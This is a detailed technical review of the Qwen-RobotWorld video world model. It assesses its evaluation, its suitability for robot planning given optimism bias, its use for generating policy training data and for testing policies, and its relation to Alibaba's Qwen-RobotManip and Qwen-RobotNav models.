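The team also shows five outdoor and five indoor examples, again with five frames each and no scores. The outdoor examples continue scenes from the four datasets in the team's driving data. The indoor examples follow written directions through simulated buildings.

The team presents these examples as evidence that the model generalizes across domains. But they all come from datasets that were also used in training, and the team does not say that it held these episodes out. The examples show that one model can generate several kinds of scene, not that it can handle a new city or an unfamiliar building.

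Five frames are also very few for judging a driving video. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 17 metres between two stills that are 1.25 seconds apart, so a reader cannot check whether it braked smoothly or whether another car vanished in between. The team could have scored the indoor examples, because the simulator records the exact route. A program could estimate the camera's path from the generated video and measure how far it stops from the correct endpoint.

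### What a fair test would add

These demonstrations would be fairer if the team drew prompts at random from a public list and published the first video for each prompt, or several generated from different random noise, instead of picking a favourite. Raters would watch the full clips in random order without knowing which model made them, and the team would report how often and how each model failed.

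Even a small test would be informative under these conditions. If three models were equally good, there would be a 1 in 81 chance that raters would prefer a particular one on all four humanoid tasks. For the one-word tests, using 100 random pairs would give a success rate with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Larger tests need automatic judges, and Rong and colleagues found that theirs agreed closely with three human raters, with a correlation of 0.93 for the combined transfer score. But *RoboWorM* (2026), a benchmark with 1,605 episodes of one-armed, two-armed and humanoid robots, found that language-model judges can miss substantial errors in the robot's motion and inconsistencies between camera views when a video looks convincing.

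## Whether the model can be used for planning

The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* lists planning among the model's possible uses but reports no test of it. The available evidence is therefore indirect and comes from what planning requires, how the Qwen team trained the model, and comparable systems that have controlled robots.

### What a planner has to do

A planner with a world model works in a loop. It proposes several actions, uses the model to predict the result of each, scores the results, carries out the best action or the start of it, and takes a new picture.

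Suppose a red cup stands behind a tall glass. A language model could propose two instructions:

- "Reach over the glass and lift the red cup by its rim."
- "Reach around the left of the glass and lift the red cup by its side."

Suppose also that the arm has enough room above the glass, but its wide gripper would probably knock the glass over if it went around. Qwen-RobotWorld can generate a video for each instruction from the same photo. Ideally, one video would show the cup rising and the other the glass tipping over.

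The planner would then need a scorer, such as a vision-language model that checks whether the cup left the table and the glass stayed upright. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) describes combining a video generator with a scorer, and lists hallucination and missing depth information among the problems with this approach.

The planner also needs a way to turn the chosen video into movement. An inverse dynamics model could infer the actions from the video, so the robot would attempt roughly what the planner scored. An existing policy could carry out the chosen sentence instead, but it might take a different path round the glass than the video shows, and then the forecast would no longer apply.

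A generated video can serve as a plan or as a forecast. A plan should show the robot how to do the task successfully, while a forecast has to show what would happen if the robot tried, including any failure. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, also makes this distinction. Choosing between the two ways of reaching the cup requires forecasts.

### When the sentence already contains the outcome

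Qwen-RobotWorld's training probably suits it better to planning than to forecasting. This is an inference from the training data, since nobody has published a measurement.

Even the short training captions indicate that an attempt worked, with phrases such as "places it on the middle shelf". *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between motor commands, which specify how a robot moves, and language instructions, which specify the outcome it should bring about.

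Let s be the photo, a the attempted action, y the outcome and v the video. The forecast a planner needs is

p(v | s, a) = Σ p(y | s, a) · p(v | s, a, y)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The factor p(y | s, a) is the chance that the attempt succeeds or fails in this scene, which is exactly what the planner wants to know. But if the caption supplies both a and y, the model can learn to generate the right video without ever learning that chance. Both instructions for the cup contain the word "lift", so the model may show the cup rising in both videos and the glass standing untouched.

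The same problem could affect navigation, where the team kept only successful episodes for training. If a robot in a hallway compares "turn left and stop in the kitchen" with "turn right and stop in the kitchen", the model may generate a kitchen on both sides, because the photo does not show where the kitchen is and the instructions in training always led to the right place.

A calculation shows how much this could hurt a planner. Suppose that reaching over the glass works in 90 percent of real attempts and reaching around it works in 40 percent. Suppose also that the model always shows success when the real attempt would succeed, but shows failure only some of the time when the real attempt would fail. The table gives the results if the scorer makes no mistakes and the planner picks at random when the videos tie.

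| Share of real failures the model shows | Videos showing success, over the glass | Videos showing success, around it | Chance of choosing the better plan from one video each | Videos per plan needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 40% | 75% | about 5 |
| 50% | 95% | 70% | 62.5% | about 16 |
| 10% | 99% | 94% | 52.5% | about 106 |

The last column uses the common rule of thumb that the expected gap should be twice its standard error. With one video per plan, a model that shows only a tenth of the failures does barely better than chance.

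### Evidence that world models are too optimistic

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, measured this tendency, which they call optimism bias, in 12 model configurations, not including Qwen-RobotWorld. They altered successful robot actions so that the actions should fail, for example through a weak grip or an early release. Models that take motor commands received the altered commands, and models that take text received an instruction describing the failure. An automatic judge then checked whether the video showed a failure.

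These are some of the results, in percent. DreamDojo is an Nvidia world model controlled by robot actions, and "GR1" marks versions adapted to the GR1 humanoid.

| Model | Input | Normal tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion | Text | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2, 5 billion | Text | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100.0 | 35.9 |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14 billion | Text | 76.0 | 30.8 |
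| Cosmos-GR1, 14 billion | Motor commands | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| DreamDojo, 2 billion | Motor commands | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 2 billion | Motor commands | 92.0 | 23.1 |

Kling completed every normal task but showed success in about 64 percent of the cases that should have failed, even though the instruction described the failure. In real planning, the instruction would not describe the failure, because it is not known in advance which proposals will fail. The text models' scores may therefore overstate how useful they are for planning.

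Wan 2.1's high score is also less impressive because the model failed 42 percent of the normal tasks, so some of the failures it "preserved" may have been ordinary mistakes.

The two DreamDojo rows are the most relevant to Qwen-RobotWorld. Adapting the smaller DreamDojo model to GR1 with mostly successful recordings made it far better at normal tasks but halved its score for preserving failures. The Qwen team likewise fine-tuned its model mainly on clips of complete actions. However, the larger DreamDojo model scored 12.8 for preserving failures before and after adaptation, so adaptation does not always lower this score.

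*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) reports that another video model also overestimated the robots' success rates.

### How developers could correct the bias

A user could start by removing the outcome from the instruction. "Move the gripper over the cup, lower it and close it" describes an attempt without saying whether the cup rises. The model could then show a failure, but it would still have learned mostly from successful clips. The instruction would also differ from the captions the model trained on, which could make the video less reliable in other ways.

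Adding recordings of failures to the training data addresses the cause more directly. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) fine-tuned a world model on only ten failed attempts to put a can into a basket. Their planner could then predict the can hitting the basket's rim, and the model could also generate successful placements, even though all ten attempts had failed. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) uses simulated failures to train robot world models. The Qwen team could do something similar by moving the gripper off target in a simulator and captioning the clips with only the attempted action.

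A separate judge can also help, especially if it influences the video during generation. *StressDream* (2026) describes a method that steers a video world model towards plausible failures described in text. The method detected substantially more failure-prone robot movements than ordinary generation did, and more than picking from several ordinary videos. But a judge that evaluates only finished clips cannot reject a bad plan if the clip shows a convincing success.

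A fairly small experiment could show how serious the problem is for Qwen-RobotWorld. The team would collect photos and instructions from real attempts, half of them failures, and generate several videos for each using prompts that don't mention the outcome. People who didn't know the real outcomes would mark each video as a success or a failure. If the model showed success about as often for the failed attempts as for the successful ones, its forecasts would be useless for choosing between plans. Repeating the test with the outcome added to the prompt would show how much the wording matters. Finally, the team could test a robot's planner with and without the videos.

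### Turning generated video into movement

Using the video as a plan avoids part of the problem, because a plan is supposed to show success. The main comparable system is LVP, one of the models Qwen-RobotWorld is compared with in the benchmarks. In *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built LVP from a Wan 2.1 model with 14 billion parameters and removed failed robot attempts from the training data. That makes sense for a model that demonstrates tasks, but would be a drawback in one that has to predict failures.

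To control a humanoid, LVP generates a three-second video of a human hand doing the task. One program estimates the hand's pose in each frame, and another reconstructs the depth of the scene to locate the wrist in space. Other programs map the finger positions onto a robot hand and calculate the arm's joint angles. For a robot with a simple gripper, the pipeline maps the motion onto the gripper instead.

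Chen and colleagues first tested the videos alone, on 100 tasks that outside participants photographed in everyday surroundings. Human raters judged that LVP completed the task with plausible motion in 59.3 percent of its videos, compared with 39.3 percent for Wan 2.1 and 7.5 percent for Cosmos-Predict 2. At least one of four LVP videos was good enough in 82 percent of tasks. A scorer that reliably picked the best of the four could therefore raise the success rate by up to 23 percentage points without any change to the generator.

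The robots succeeded less often. On four basic tasks with a gripper, LVP succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts, compared with 5 for the policy π0 and none for the policy OpenVLA. With unfamiliar objects and scenes, LVP succeeded 13 times, π0 once and OpenVLA never. The humanoid's dexterous hand succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts at tasks such as opening a door, wiping a table and scooping coffee beans. Text-guided video can therefore produce useful movements on real robots, but the approach was still unreliable, since the gripper failed in about two thirds of attempts.

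*Vidar* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used an inverse dynamics model instead of tracking a hand. Its generator produces a video of the robot itself. A small network masks out the pixels that do not help identify the action, and another network estimates the action from the rest. Because the inverse dynamics model is specific to one robot, it needs recordings of that robot's movements. *Vidar* used about 20 minutes of demonstrations covering 81 tasks, and fine-tuned the video generator on the same recordings.

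In the RoboTwin simulator, Vidar succeeded in 60.0 percent of attempts across 50 tasks in tidy scenes, but in only 14.5 percent when the scenes varied randomly. Feng and colleagues had collected demonstrations only in the tidy scenes. The drop suggests that a general video generator is not enough to make the robot's movements robust.

Vidar came last on DreamGen Bench, WorldModelBench and PBench in the Qwen team's comparison, yet it is one of the few models there that researchers have used to control real robots. A model can evidently produce usable movements without high video scores, at least after fine-tuning on the target robot. Qwen-RobotWorld's better scores therefore don't establish that its videos would convert into better movements.

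A pipeline like Vidar's would be a natural first test for Qwen-RobotWorld. A laboratory with access to the model could fine-tune it on a small set of demonstrations, train an inverse dynamics model on the same recordings, and count how often the robot succeeds.

### Choosing between predicted outcomes

The experiments so far mostly use video as a plan. *World Action Planner* tests the whole planning loop, including the choice between actions. A vision-language model proposes movements such as moving to a point, rotating or grasping. The world model then generates a video of the result, and the vision-language model checks it for problems. For example, if the video shows a can about to hit the rim of a basket, the planner raises the gripper's target. It then generates videos for several nearby targets, carries out the best one and looks at the scene again.

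The most useful comparison is with the same planner acting directly on its proposals, without the world model. Average success rates were:

| Setting | Without the world model | With the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in a row, simulated | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| Objects in new positions, simulated | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| New tasks, simulated | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| New tasks, real robot | 10.0% | 65.0% |

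In 40 real-robot attempts per method, the world model raised the number of successes from 4 to 26. That is strong evidence that generated video can improve a robot's choices. But this world model receives drawings of the robot's future poses instead of a sentence, so it only has to predict how objects respond to a path it has been given.

In Zhang, Huang and Du's analysis, part of the gap between the chosen action and the best one shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of candidates and d is the number of dimensions the planner searches. In three dimensions, halving that part requires eight times as many candidates. More candidates do not reduce errors in the world model or in the ranking, which are separate terms in their bound on the gap.

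Predicting the effects of small differences between movements is hard even for models that receive motor commands. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) gives the example of a gripper that grasps a cube, misses it or pushes it away depending on slight differences in how it moves toward the cube. The researchers added known random deviations to a robot's movements while recording, then trained the world model so that its videos changed with those deviations as the real recordings did.

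The planning test used five versions of a policy, each proposing movements for a simulated arm. Choosing among the proposals at random gave an average success rate of 46.7 percent. Choosing with DreamDojo's forecasts and a trained scorer raised it to 60.0 percent, and the additional training raised it to 68.3 percent. An instruction such as "reach around the left of the glass" does not specify such deviations, so Qwen-RobotWorld could not learn from them in this way without a more precise input.

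*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for Cosmos Policy, a model that generates movements together with a picture of their result. The study tried 16 candidate movements in each of 48 simulated situations, resetting the simulator to the same situation each time. Choosing at random led to success in 68.9 percent of cases, while always choosing the best candidate would have led to success in 79.2 percent. In 42 of the 48 situations, either all candidates succeeded or all failed, so the choice made no difference.

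In a separate test on 24 tasks, the policy alone succeeded in 65.9 percent of attempts. Choosing among four candidates per decision raised this to only 66.8 percent with the best scorer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two scorers based on a small vision-language model gave all four candidates the same score in 60 and 79 percent of decisions. However, the scorers received only a predicted moment, and a full video would have given them more information.

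The contrast with *World Action Planner* suggests that the candidate plans matter as much as the forecasts. Comparing four nearly identical ways of reaching over a glass helps little if all of them work. Written instructions could help, because a language model can propose clearly different strategies, such as moving the glass away first. Qwen-RobotWorld may therefore be better suited to choosing a broad strategy than to adjusting a grasp by a centimetre, provided its forecasts can show failure.

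### Computing time, clip length and accumulating errors

The Qwen team does not report how long its model takes to generate a clip, but the model's published dimensions allow a rough estimate. If the transformer blocks have the usual proportions, one denoising step for a full-length clip takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need six seconds per step, or four minutes for 40 steps. Eight of these processors working together could reduce this to half a minute at best.

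Vidar's speed is similar. Feng and colleagues needed about 25 seconds on eight processors to generate a 7.5-second video at only 8 frames per second. Their robot then carried out the whole movement without a new video, so it could not correct its plan if an object slipped. *Vidarc* (2025) describes a closed-loop successor designed to respond faster.

Waiting half a minute for a video may be acceptable before a robot clears a table, but not while a cup is sliding. The wait also grows with the number of videos. In the calculation for the cup behind the glass, a model that showed half of all failures needed about 16 videos per plan, so comparing the two plans would take 16 minutes at half a minute per video. Developers can shorten the wait by training a model that is smaller or needs fewer steps, but they would have to check that the faster model still shows failures.

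Clip length also limits planning. If a clip lasts about five seconds, a 30-second task needs six clips in a row. If each clip has a 90 percent chance of staying close to what would really happen, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. In practice it could be lower, because mistakes carry over from one clip to the next.

Giving the model more frames from the previous clip can reduce such errors. LVP can use up to 24 earlier frames when it extends a video, and Chen and colleagues show examples with three stages. Qwen-RobotWorld's basic mode uses only one frame. *WorldGuide* (2026) combines a video model with a planner that chooses the next instruction based on the clips generated so far. If a clip wrongly shows the glass out of the way, such a planner will move on to the cup too early.

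Restarting from a new photo after each movement stops errors in the pictures from accumulating, but it does not undo a bad decision. If the robot puts the glass where it blocks the next step, the new photo shows the problem only once the glass is already there.

### Alternatives to generating a video before each action

Some systems, such as V-JEPA 2, avoid much of this computation by planning without generating video. *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes V-JEPA 2 as a world model that predicts latents from a robot's actions and that its developers trained further for planning. Such a planner can compare the predicted latents with those of a photo of the goal, such as the cup on the shelf, and choose the action whose predicted latents are closest to the photo's. It needs neither a video decoder nor a vision-language model to score the result.

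Qwen-RobotWorld's latents are less suitable for such comparisons. Because they describe appearance, a change in lighting could affect the result more than a missed grasp would. Using them for scoring would probably require an additional network.

World action models predict video and robot movements together, so they do not need a separate program to convert one into the other. Nvidia's DreamZero is an early example. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that DreamZero puts video and action tokens into a single sequence and removes the noise from both together. During operation, DreamZero updates its predictions with real camera images.

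The same paper introduces LingBot-VA 2.0, a world action model designed for speed. Its developers argue that ordinary video generators are too slow for closed-loop control and that their latents preserve appearance better than physical structure. Both criticisms also apply to Qwen-RobotWorld's design. LingBot-VA 2.0 predicts the next latents while the robot is still moving, then corrects them with the latest camera image. It can issue up to 225 movements per second, although this peak rate doesn't measure how good the movements are.

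Such models can perform well on familiar tasks. Sidorov and colleagues adapted one, GreenWAM, to a real humanoid, which completed 95.6 percent of instructions similar to those in its training. A policy adapted from Cosmos 3 Edge, the model they had started from, completed 88.9 percent, and π0.5 completed 84.4 percent. The percentages match 43, 40 and 38 successes in 45 attempts, so GreenWAM may have succeeded only three more times than the Cosmos policy. These results are much better than LVP's, but Chen and colleagues sought out unfamiliar tasks for LVP.

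Such a policy can benefit from learning to predict video even if it does not compare several futures before acting. When Sidorov and colleagues kept the prediction tasks in GreenWAM's training while turning it into a policy, success in randomly varied scenes rose by 8.0 percent. Fast-WAM examines more directly whether a policy can use predictive information without generating images of the future at every step, and Yuan and colleagues list it among several projects that do so.

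If that works well, Qwen-RobotWorld could be more useful as a starting point for a policy than as a generator that runs before each movement. The team would have to add an action output and train it on recordings that include the robot's movements, which the captions do not contain. That would bring back the mismatch between control formats that the captions avoid.

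## Generating training data and testing robot policies

The Qwen team proposes two uses for its model besides planning: generating data to train policies, and testing policies in generated video instead of on a real robot. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* contains no experiment on either use. Other developers have tried both with their own models, and their results show what Qwen-RobotWorld would still need.

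### The DreamGen recipe

A policy learns by imitating a robot's recorded movements, but a generated video comes without any, and its caption is too coarse to replace them. Jang and colleagues get around this in DreamGen by estimating the movements from the finished video. Their recipe has four steps:

1. They fine-tune a video model, usually Wan 2.1, on recordings of the target robot under human control. By default they train only a small set of added weights, so that the model forgets less of what it learned from internet video.
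2. They photograph new starting scenes, write instructions and generate a video for each.
3. An inverse dynamics model takes two frames and estimates the series of movements between them. It then shifts along the video and repeats this until the end. It learned to do so from real recordings of the same robot.
4. They train a policy on the videos and the estimated movements, either alone or mixed in equal parts with real recordings.

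They tested the recipe on nine real tasks, including folding towels, wiping up liquid and using a hammer. Most tasks had only 10 to 13 real recordings. The table shows average success rates.

| Robot | Tasks | Real recordings only | With generated data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid | 4 | 37.0% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm | 3 | 23.0% | 37.0% |
| SO-100, a low-cost arm | 2 | 21.0% | 45.5% |

In a simulator with 24 household tasks, adding generated data raised the policy's success rate whether it had 720, 2,400 or 7,200 real demonstrations to learn from. Each doubling of the number of generated videos added about the same number of percentage points. A policy trained on generated data alone succeeded in 20.6 percent of attempts.

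Jang and colleagues used generated videos to train a robot on behaviours for which they had no recordings. They fine-tuned the video model on 2,884 recordings of GR1 picking things up and putting them down, then generated 50 videos for each of 14 other behaviours, such as ironing a shirt or opening a microwave. A policy trained only on these videos scored 43.2 percent on average, with results ranging from 10 percent for closing a lunchbox to 95 percent for watering flowers. A policy trained on the real pick-and-place recordings averaged 11.2 percent. The scores include partial credit, such as half a point for lifting the bottle in a pouring task. Another 13 tasks took place in new surroundings, some with familiar behaviours and some with new ones. The average score on these tasks was 28.5 percent, while the comparison policy mostly scored zero.

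Qwen-RobotWorld could replace Wan 2.1 in the first two steps. It has already learned from many robots, and it ranked first among six models on DreamGen Bench. It is probably biased towards showing success, but this would do less harm here than in planning, because a demonstration is supposed to succeed.

Contact errors in the generated videos would still harm the policy. If the cup rises in the video while the gripper closes beside it, the inverse dynamics model will recover the movements of a miss, and the policy will learn to miss. A laboratory would therefore have to filter out videos with false contact. It would also need real recordings of its own robot to train the inverse dynamics model, and Jang and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method can work without such recordings. Scene2Robot avoids the estimation step because its simulator already supplies the joint angles.

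### GigaWorld-0 and other models as data sources

GigaWorld-0 is a world model that its developers presented in 2025 as a "data engine" for robots. It is also the GigaWorld in the Qwen team's benchmark comparisons. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, tested it and five other models as data sources. They trained policies on each model's generated recordings and measured success in two simulators, RoboTwin and LIBERO, and on a real two-armed robot. These are the success rates in percent:

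| Data source | RoboTwin, task 1 | RoboTwin, task 2 | LIBERO | Real robot, pouring water | Real robot, wiping a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Genie Envisioner | 7 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| TesserAct | 1 | 35 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Vidar | 13 | 53 | 22 | 40 | 0 |
| Wan 2.2 | 15 | 41 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| CogVideoX | 3 | 28 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

GigaWorld did poorly for a model designed to produce training data. It scored higher than Vidar on all four benchmarks in the Qwen team's report, yet policies trained on Vidar's data did better in four of these five tests and tied in the fifth. The two groups may have used different versions of the models, but the reversal is consistent enough to cast doubt on how well video benchmarks predict a model's usefulness for generating training data.

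The real-robot scores come from only 10 to 20 attempts each, so 10 percent can mean a single success. They are far below the DreamGen results. The tasks, policies and amounts of real data all differ, so the gap does not show which step failed, only that generated data can be valuable in one setup and nearly worthless in another.

### Running a policy inside a world model

A policy test starts from a real photo. At each step, the policy π chooses a movement a(t) from the current view o(t) and the instruction l, and the world model M generates the next view:

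a(t) = π(o(t), l)

o(t+1) ~ M(o(0), …, o(t), a(t))

The cycle repeats for perhaps half a minute, and then a person or a vision-language model scores the result.

Qwen-RobotWorld does not fit into this loop as it stands, because the policy outputs numbers, such as a gripper movement of two centimetres to the left, while the model takes sentences as input. Giving the model only the task instruction, such as "place the red cup on the shelf", would not solve this. The model would have no information about the policy's movements, so a good policy and a bad one would get the same videos. Both would probably pass, since the training captions usually include the outcome.

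An adapter could translate each movement into its own sentence. However, the training captions describe whole actions in words such as "slowly" and "to the right", so the model has had little chance to learn what two centimetres looks like. Retraining it to accept movements directly seems more promising. Accuracy matters because, as Hou and colleagues explain in their survey, a plausible future that does not match the action is of limited value in a closed loop.

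### RoboWorld's agreement with real trials

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) retrained a much smaller model in this way, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. A small network encodes the position of the robot's gripper for each frame, and the video model receives the result through cross-attention. Some policies output joint velocities instead of positions, so the researchers added a simple adapter to convert velocities to positions, which is easier than turning movements into sentences.

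Jeon and colleagues also changed the model to generate frames in order, each based on the earlier ones. Such a model normally trains on real frames but later has to continue from its own flawed ones, so its errors grow. They therefore trained it on frames that it had partly generated itself, mixed with real frames to keep each movement matched to its true result. In a small preliminary experiment, two other methods that trained on the model's own output produced plausible video but followed the commanded movements less well.

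The main test used RoboArena, a benchmark in which researchers test policies on real robots of one standard type. Jeon and colleagues took the starting images from those trials, ran eight of the same policies inside RoboWorld and generated 4,186 videos of 30 seconds each. GPT-4o scored the robot's progress from 0 to 5 using the two fixed cameras. It used the wrist camera to spot errors by the world model, so that a policy would not lose all its points because a cup vanished from the video.

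The policies' scores correlated almost perfectly with the real leaderboard (Pearson correlation 0.989, rank correlation 0.970). This is the best evidence so far that a video world model can rank policies. Even with only eight policies, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the Pearson correlation is about 0.94 to 0.998, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

The correlation supports only a narrow conclusion. It does not measure whether the scores are too high overall, since adding 20 points to every policy's score would leave it unchanged. It is based on averages over hundreds of runs, which can be right even when many individual videos are wrong. The world model had also trained on recordings from the same type of robot, though not from the same places.

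The whole test took 100 hours on an H100 graphics processor, including running the policies. At the earlier estimate of four minutes per five-second clip on one processor, Qwen-RobotWorld would need about 1,700 hours to generate the same amount of video.

### What makes a world model a good evaluator

In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared many world models to find which properties matter for this job. They drew on entries from over 100 teams in a public challenge and chained 324,000 short generated segments into long runs. People then scored each run from 0 to 3. A run got 2 or 3 if its outcome (success or failure) matched that of the real robot's attempt, and 0 or 1 if it did not. Better-looking videos got the higher of the two possible scores.

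Several of their findings bear on Qwen-RobotWorld:

- **Memory.** Models that made good short clips often deteriorated over 40 seconds. Adding a memory that keeps the first frame and a selection of later ones raised the PSNR of one Wan model in the last eight seconds from 13.4 to 17.4. Qwen-RobotWorld's basic mode carries over a single frame.
- **The form of the input.** The researchers compared ways of feeding movements into the same Wan model. Its score for following the correct path was 0.158 with no movement input, 0.162 with cross-attention and 0.353 with maps that show the movement at the matching place in the picture. RoboWorld's results suggest that cross-attention can work with suitable training, but a map seems the safer choice.
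- **Size.** A Wan model with 5 billion parameters had a higher average score than an LTX model with 22 billion, so Qwen-RobotWorld's 20 billion are no guarantee of anything.

Scene2Robot comes closest to accepting such a map, because it takes a rendered video of the robot's movement as input. But it also needs a video showing how the objects move, which is what a policy test is supposed to determine.

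Ma and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that adding general video of physical events to robot recordings makes a better evaluator. That would support the Qwen team's decision to keep 30 percent general video. But the gain comes almost entirely from photometric consistency, a measure of stable textures that they call misleading. Adding general video slightly lowers the average of the other six metrics, from 0.619 to 0.612.

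The headline result for their own model, GigaWorld-1, is a 14.9 percent improvement over the 5-billion-parameter Wan model on an average of six video metrics, which do not measure agreement with real robots. In a separate test on four tasks, GigaWorld-1's success rates were closer to the real ones than those of three challenge entries. Two of those entries predicted success too often, the same error that makes video models risky as planners.

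### Training a policy inside a world model

A harder test is to train a policy in the generated world and then check whether it performs better outside it. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, including actions that work only because of mistakes in the world model. If cups in the generated video stick to the gripper at the slightest touch, the policy may learn a light touch that won't pick up a cup anywhere else.

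WorldArena 2.0 has a track for training robot policies inside world models. The organizers provide a starting policy and a reward model that scores its attempts. The policy makes groups of attempts inside the submitted world model, and training makes the movements in the better attempts more likely. The trained policy then has to perform the task in the RoboTwin simulator.

Jin and colleagues ran this procedure with seven world models on two tasks. The table shows the starting policy's result, the best result with a learned world model, and the result of training in RoboTwin itself.

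| Where the policy trained | Ringing a bell | Adjusting a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no further training | 43.75% | 55.08% |
| Best learned world model | 75.00% (WoVR) | 70.70% (Ctrl-World) |
| RoboTwin simulator | 87.30% | 78.90% |

The best world models thus improved policies about two thirds as much as the simulator did. Others hardly helped. With iVideoGPT, success at adjusting the bottle rose by about one point under the same reward. Jin and colleagues report the best score reached during each training run, so a typical result would be somewhat lower. On a real robot, policies trained in WoVR and Ctrl-World completed 25 and 30 percent of the stages in a bottle-lifting task, compared with 10 percent for the starting policy.

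DreamX-Phi tied for second place on 12 August 2026 in this track, which covered only the bottle-adjusting task. According to *DreamX-Phi 1.0*, the policy trained in DreamX-Phi succeeded in 67.19 percent of attempts, against 68.75 percent for the leader. The published scores are consistent with 512 attempts, which would make the sampling error about 2 points, so the two are effectively level.

DreamX-Phi takes the gripper positions of both arms as input, and its developers deliberately kept failed attempts in the training data. Qwen-RobotWorld differs in both respects, and it would need a new input for movements to enter this track.

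### Whether good-looking video predicts usefulness

Ma and colleagues measured how well various video metrics predict their human scores for evaluators. The correlations vary widely:

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Whether objects stay the same | 0.88 |
| Perspectivity | Whether size, light and overlap look right in depth | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Whether the requested action happens | 0.84 |
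| Semantic alignment | Whether a description of the video matches one of the real recording | 0.11 |
| Interaction quality | Whether contact looks physical to a vision-language model | −0.11 |
| Photometric consistency | Whether textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| Background consistency | Whether the background stays the same | −0.45 |

The top rows link attractive video with useful video, partly because the human scores include a point for visual quality. The values at the bottom are negative because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but is useless for testing a policy. The result for interaction quality is also a reason for caution about benchmarks that rely on general vision-language models to judge physics, as several of the Qwen team's do.

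The WorldArena results allow a rough comparison between overall video scores and a measure of usefulness that gives no points for appearance. Four models have both an overall video score from the first version of the competition and a policy-training score for the bottle task. In the August standings, the models are in the same order on both scores: DreamX-Phi, Ctrl-World, IRASim and Cosmos-Predict 2.5. However, a later revision of Jin and colleagues' paper raises Ctrl-World from 62.50 to 70.70 percent and Cosmos from 59.38 to 63.48, which lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.6. Four models are too few to show whether the two scores generally agree.

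Visual quality is a particularly poor guide when judging general video generators. Jin and colleagues found that Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual quality, but Ctrl-World and IRASim, which take robot movements as input, scored more than three times as high on following the correct path. Even success in a simulator only weakly predicted success on the real robot.

Qwen-RobotWorld's gripper-path scores on EWMBench are therefore more encouraging than its totals on the other benchmarks, but they still measure how well the model imitates a successful recording. Testing a policy would require the model to follow bad movements just as faithfully, which none of its published scores measure.

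## How the manipulation and navigation models relate to it

Alibaba's manipulation model, Qwen-RobotManip, and its navigation model, Qwen-RobotNav, both choose their actions without a generated video of the result. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* does not mention Qwen-RobotWorld, even in its references, and neither does the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (Jiazhao Zhang, Gengze Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The technical reports describe no robot that combines all three models in the suite, but in principle one could use them to fetch a cup. Qwen-RobotNav would steer the robot to the kitchen, Qwen-RobotWorld would preview ways of picking up the cup, and Qwen-RobotManip would move the arm.

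The three models also differ a good deal in design:

| | Qwen-RobotManip | Qwen-RobotNav | Qwen-RobotWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model inside | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3-VL, 2 to 8 billion | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion, frozen |
| Output | A short series of arm movements | Eight waypoints | Video |
| Format for actions | 80 numbers | Positions and headings on the floor | Sentences |
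| Training data | About 38,100 hours | 15.6 million samples | About 8.6 million clips |

The world, manipulation and navigation models each contain a different generation of Qwen's vision-language models, so one can't use another's hidden states without further training. Without that training, they could exchange only final outputs, such as sentences, images and lists of movements.

### Qwen-RobotManip

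Qwen-RobotManip is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Qwen3.5 processes the camera images and the instruction, and a small diffusion transformer turns the resulting hidden states and the robot's joint readings into a short series of movements. Like Qwen-RobotWorld, Qwen-RobotManip uses flow matching, but it removes noise from this series of movements instead of a video and usually needs only four steps.

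Its developers faced the same mismatch between control formats that led the world-model team to use sentences. They kept the controls as numbers and gave them a common layout. The layout has 29 places for each arm: seven for joint angles, nine for the gripper's position and orientation, one for its opening and twelve for finger joints. Another 22 places are reserved for additions such as a moving base. A one-armed robot leaves the second arm's places empty, and training ignores them.

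The model also expresses gripper movements relative to the camera. If two robots each move a cup toward the right of the picture, the numbers describing their movements are similar even if the robots' bases face different ways. The developers tested this by training one policy on 6,000 demonstrations from one two-armed robot and 130 from another. The second robot attempted four tasks for which it had no demonstrations and succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts, compared with 5 without the camera-based format and 3 without the common layout.

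This format could also be useful for Qwen-RobotWorld. Software could draw a camera-based movement onto the picture and give the world model that drawing instead of a sentence. In the *GigaWorld-1* experiments, maps of this kind steered a Wan model much better than cross-attention did. A version of Qwen-RobotWorld retrained to take such drawings could serve as a test environment for Qwen-RobotManip, provided the cameras were calibrated.

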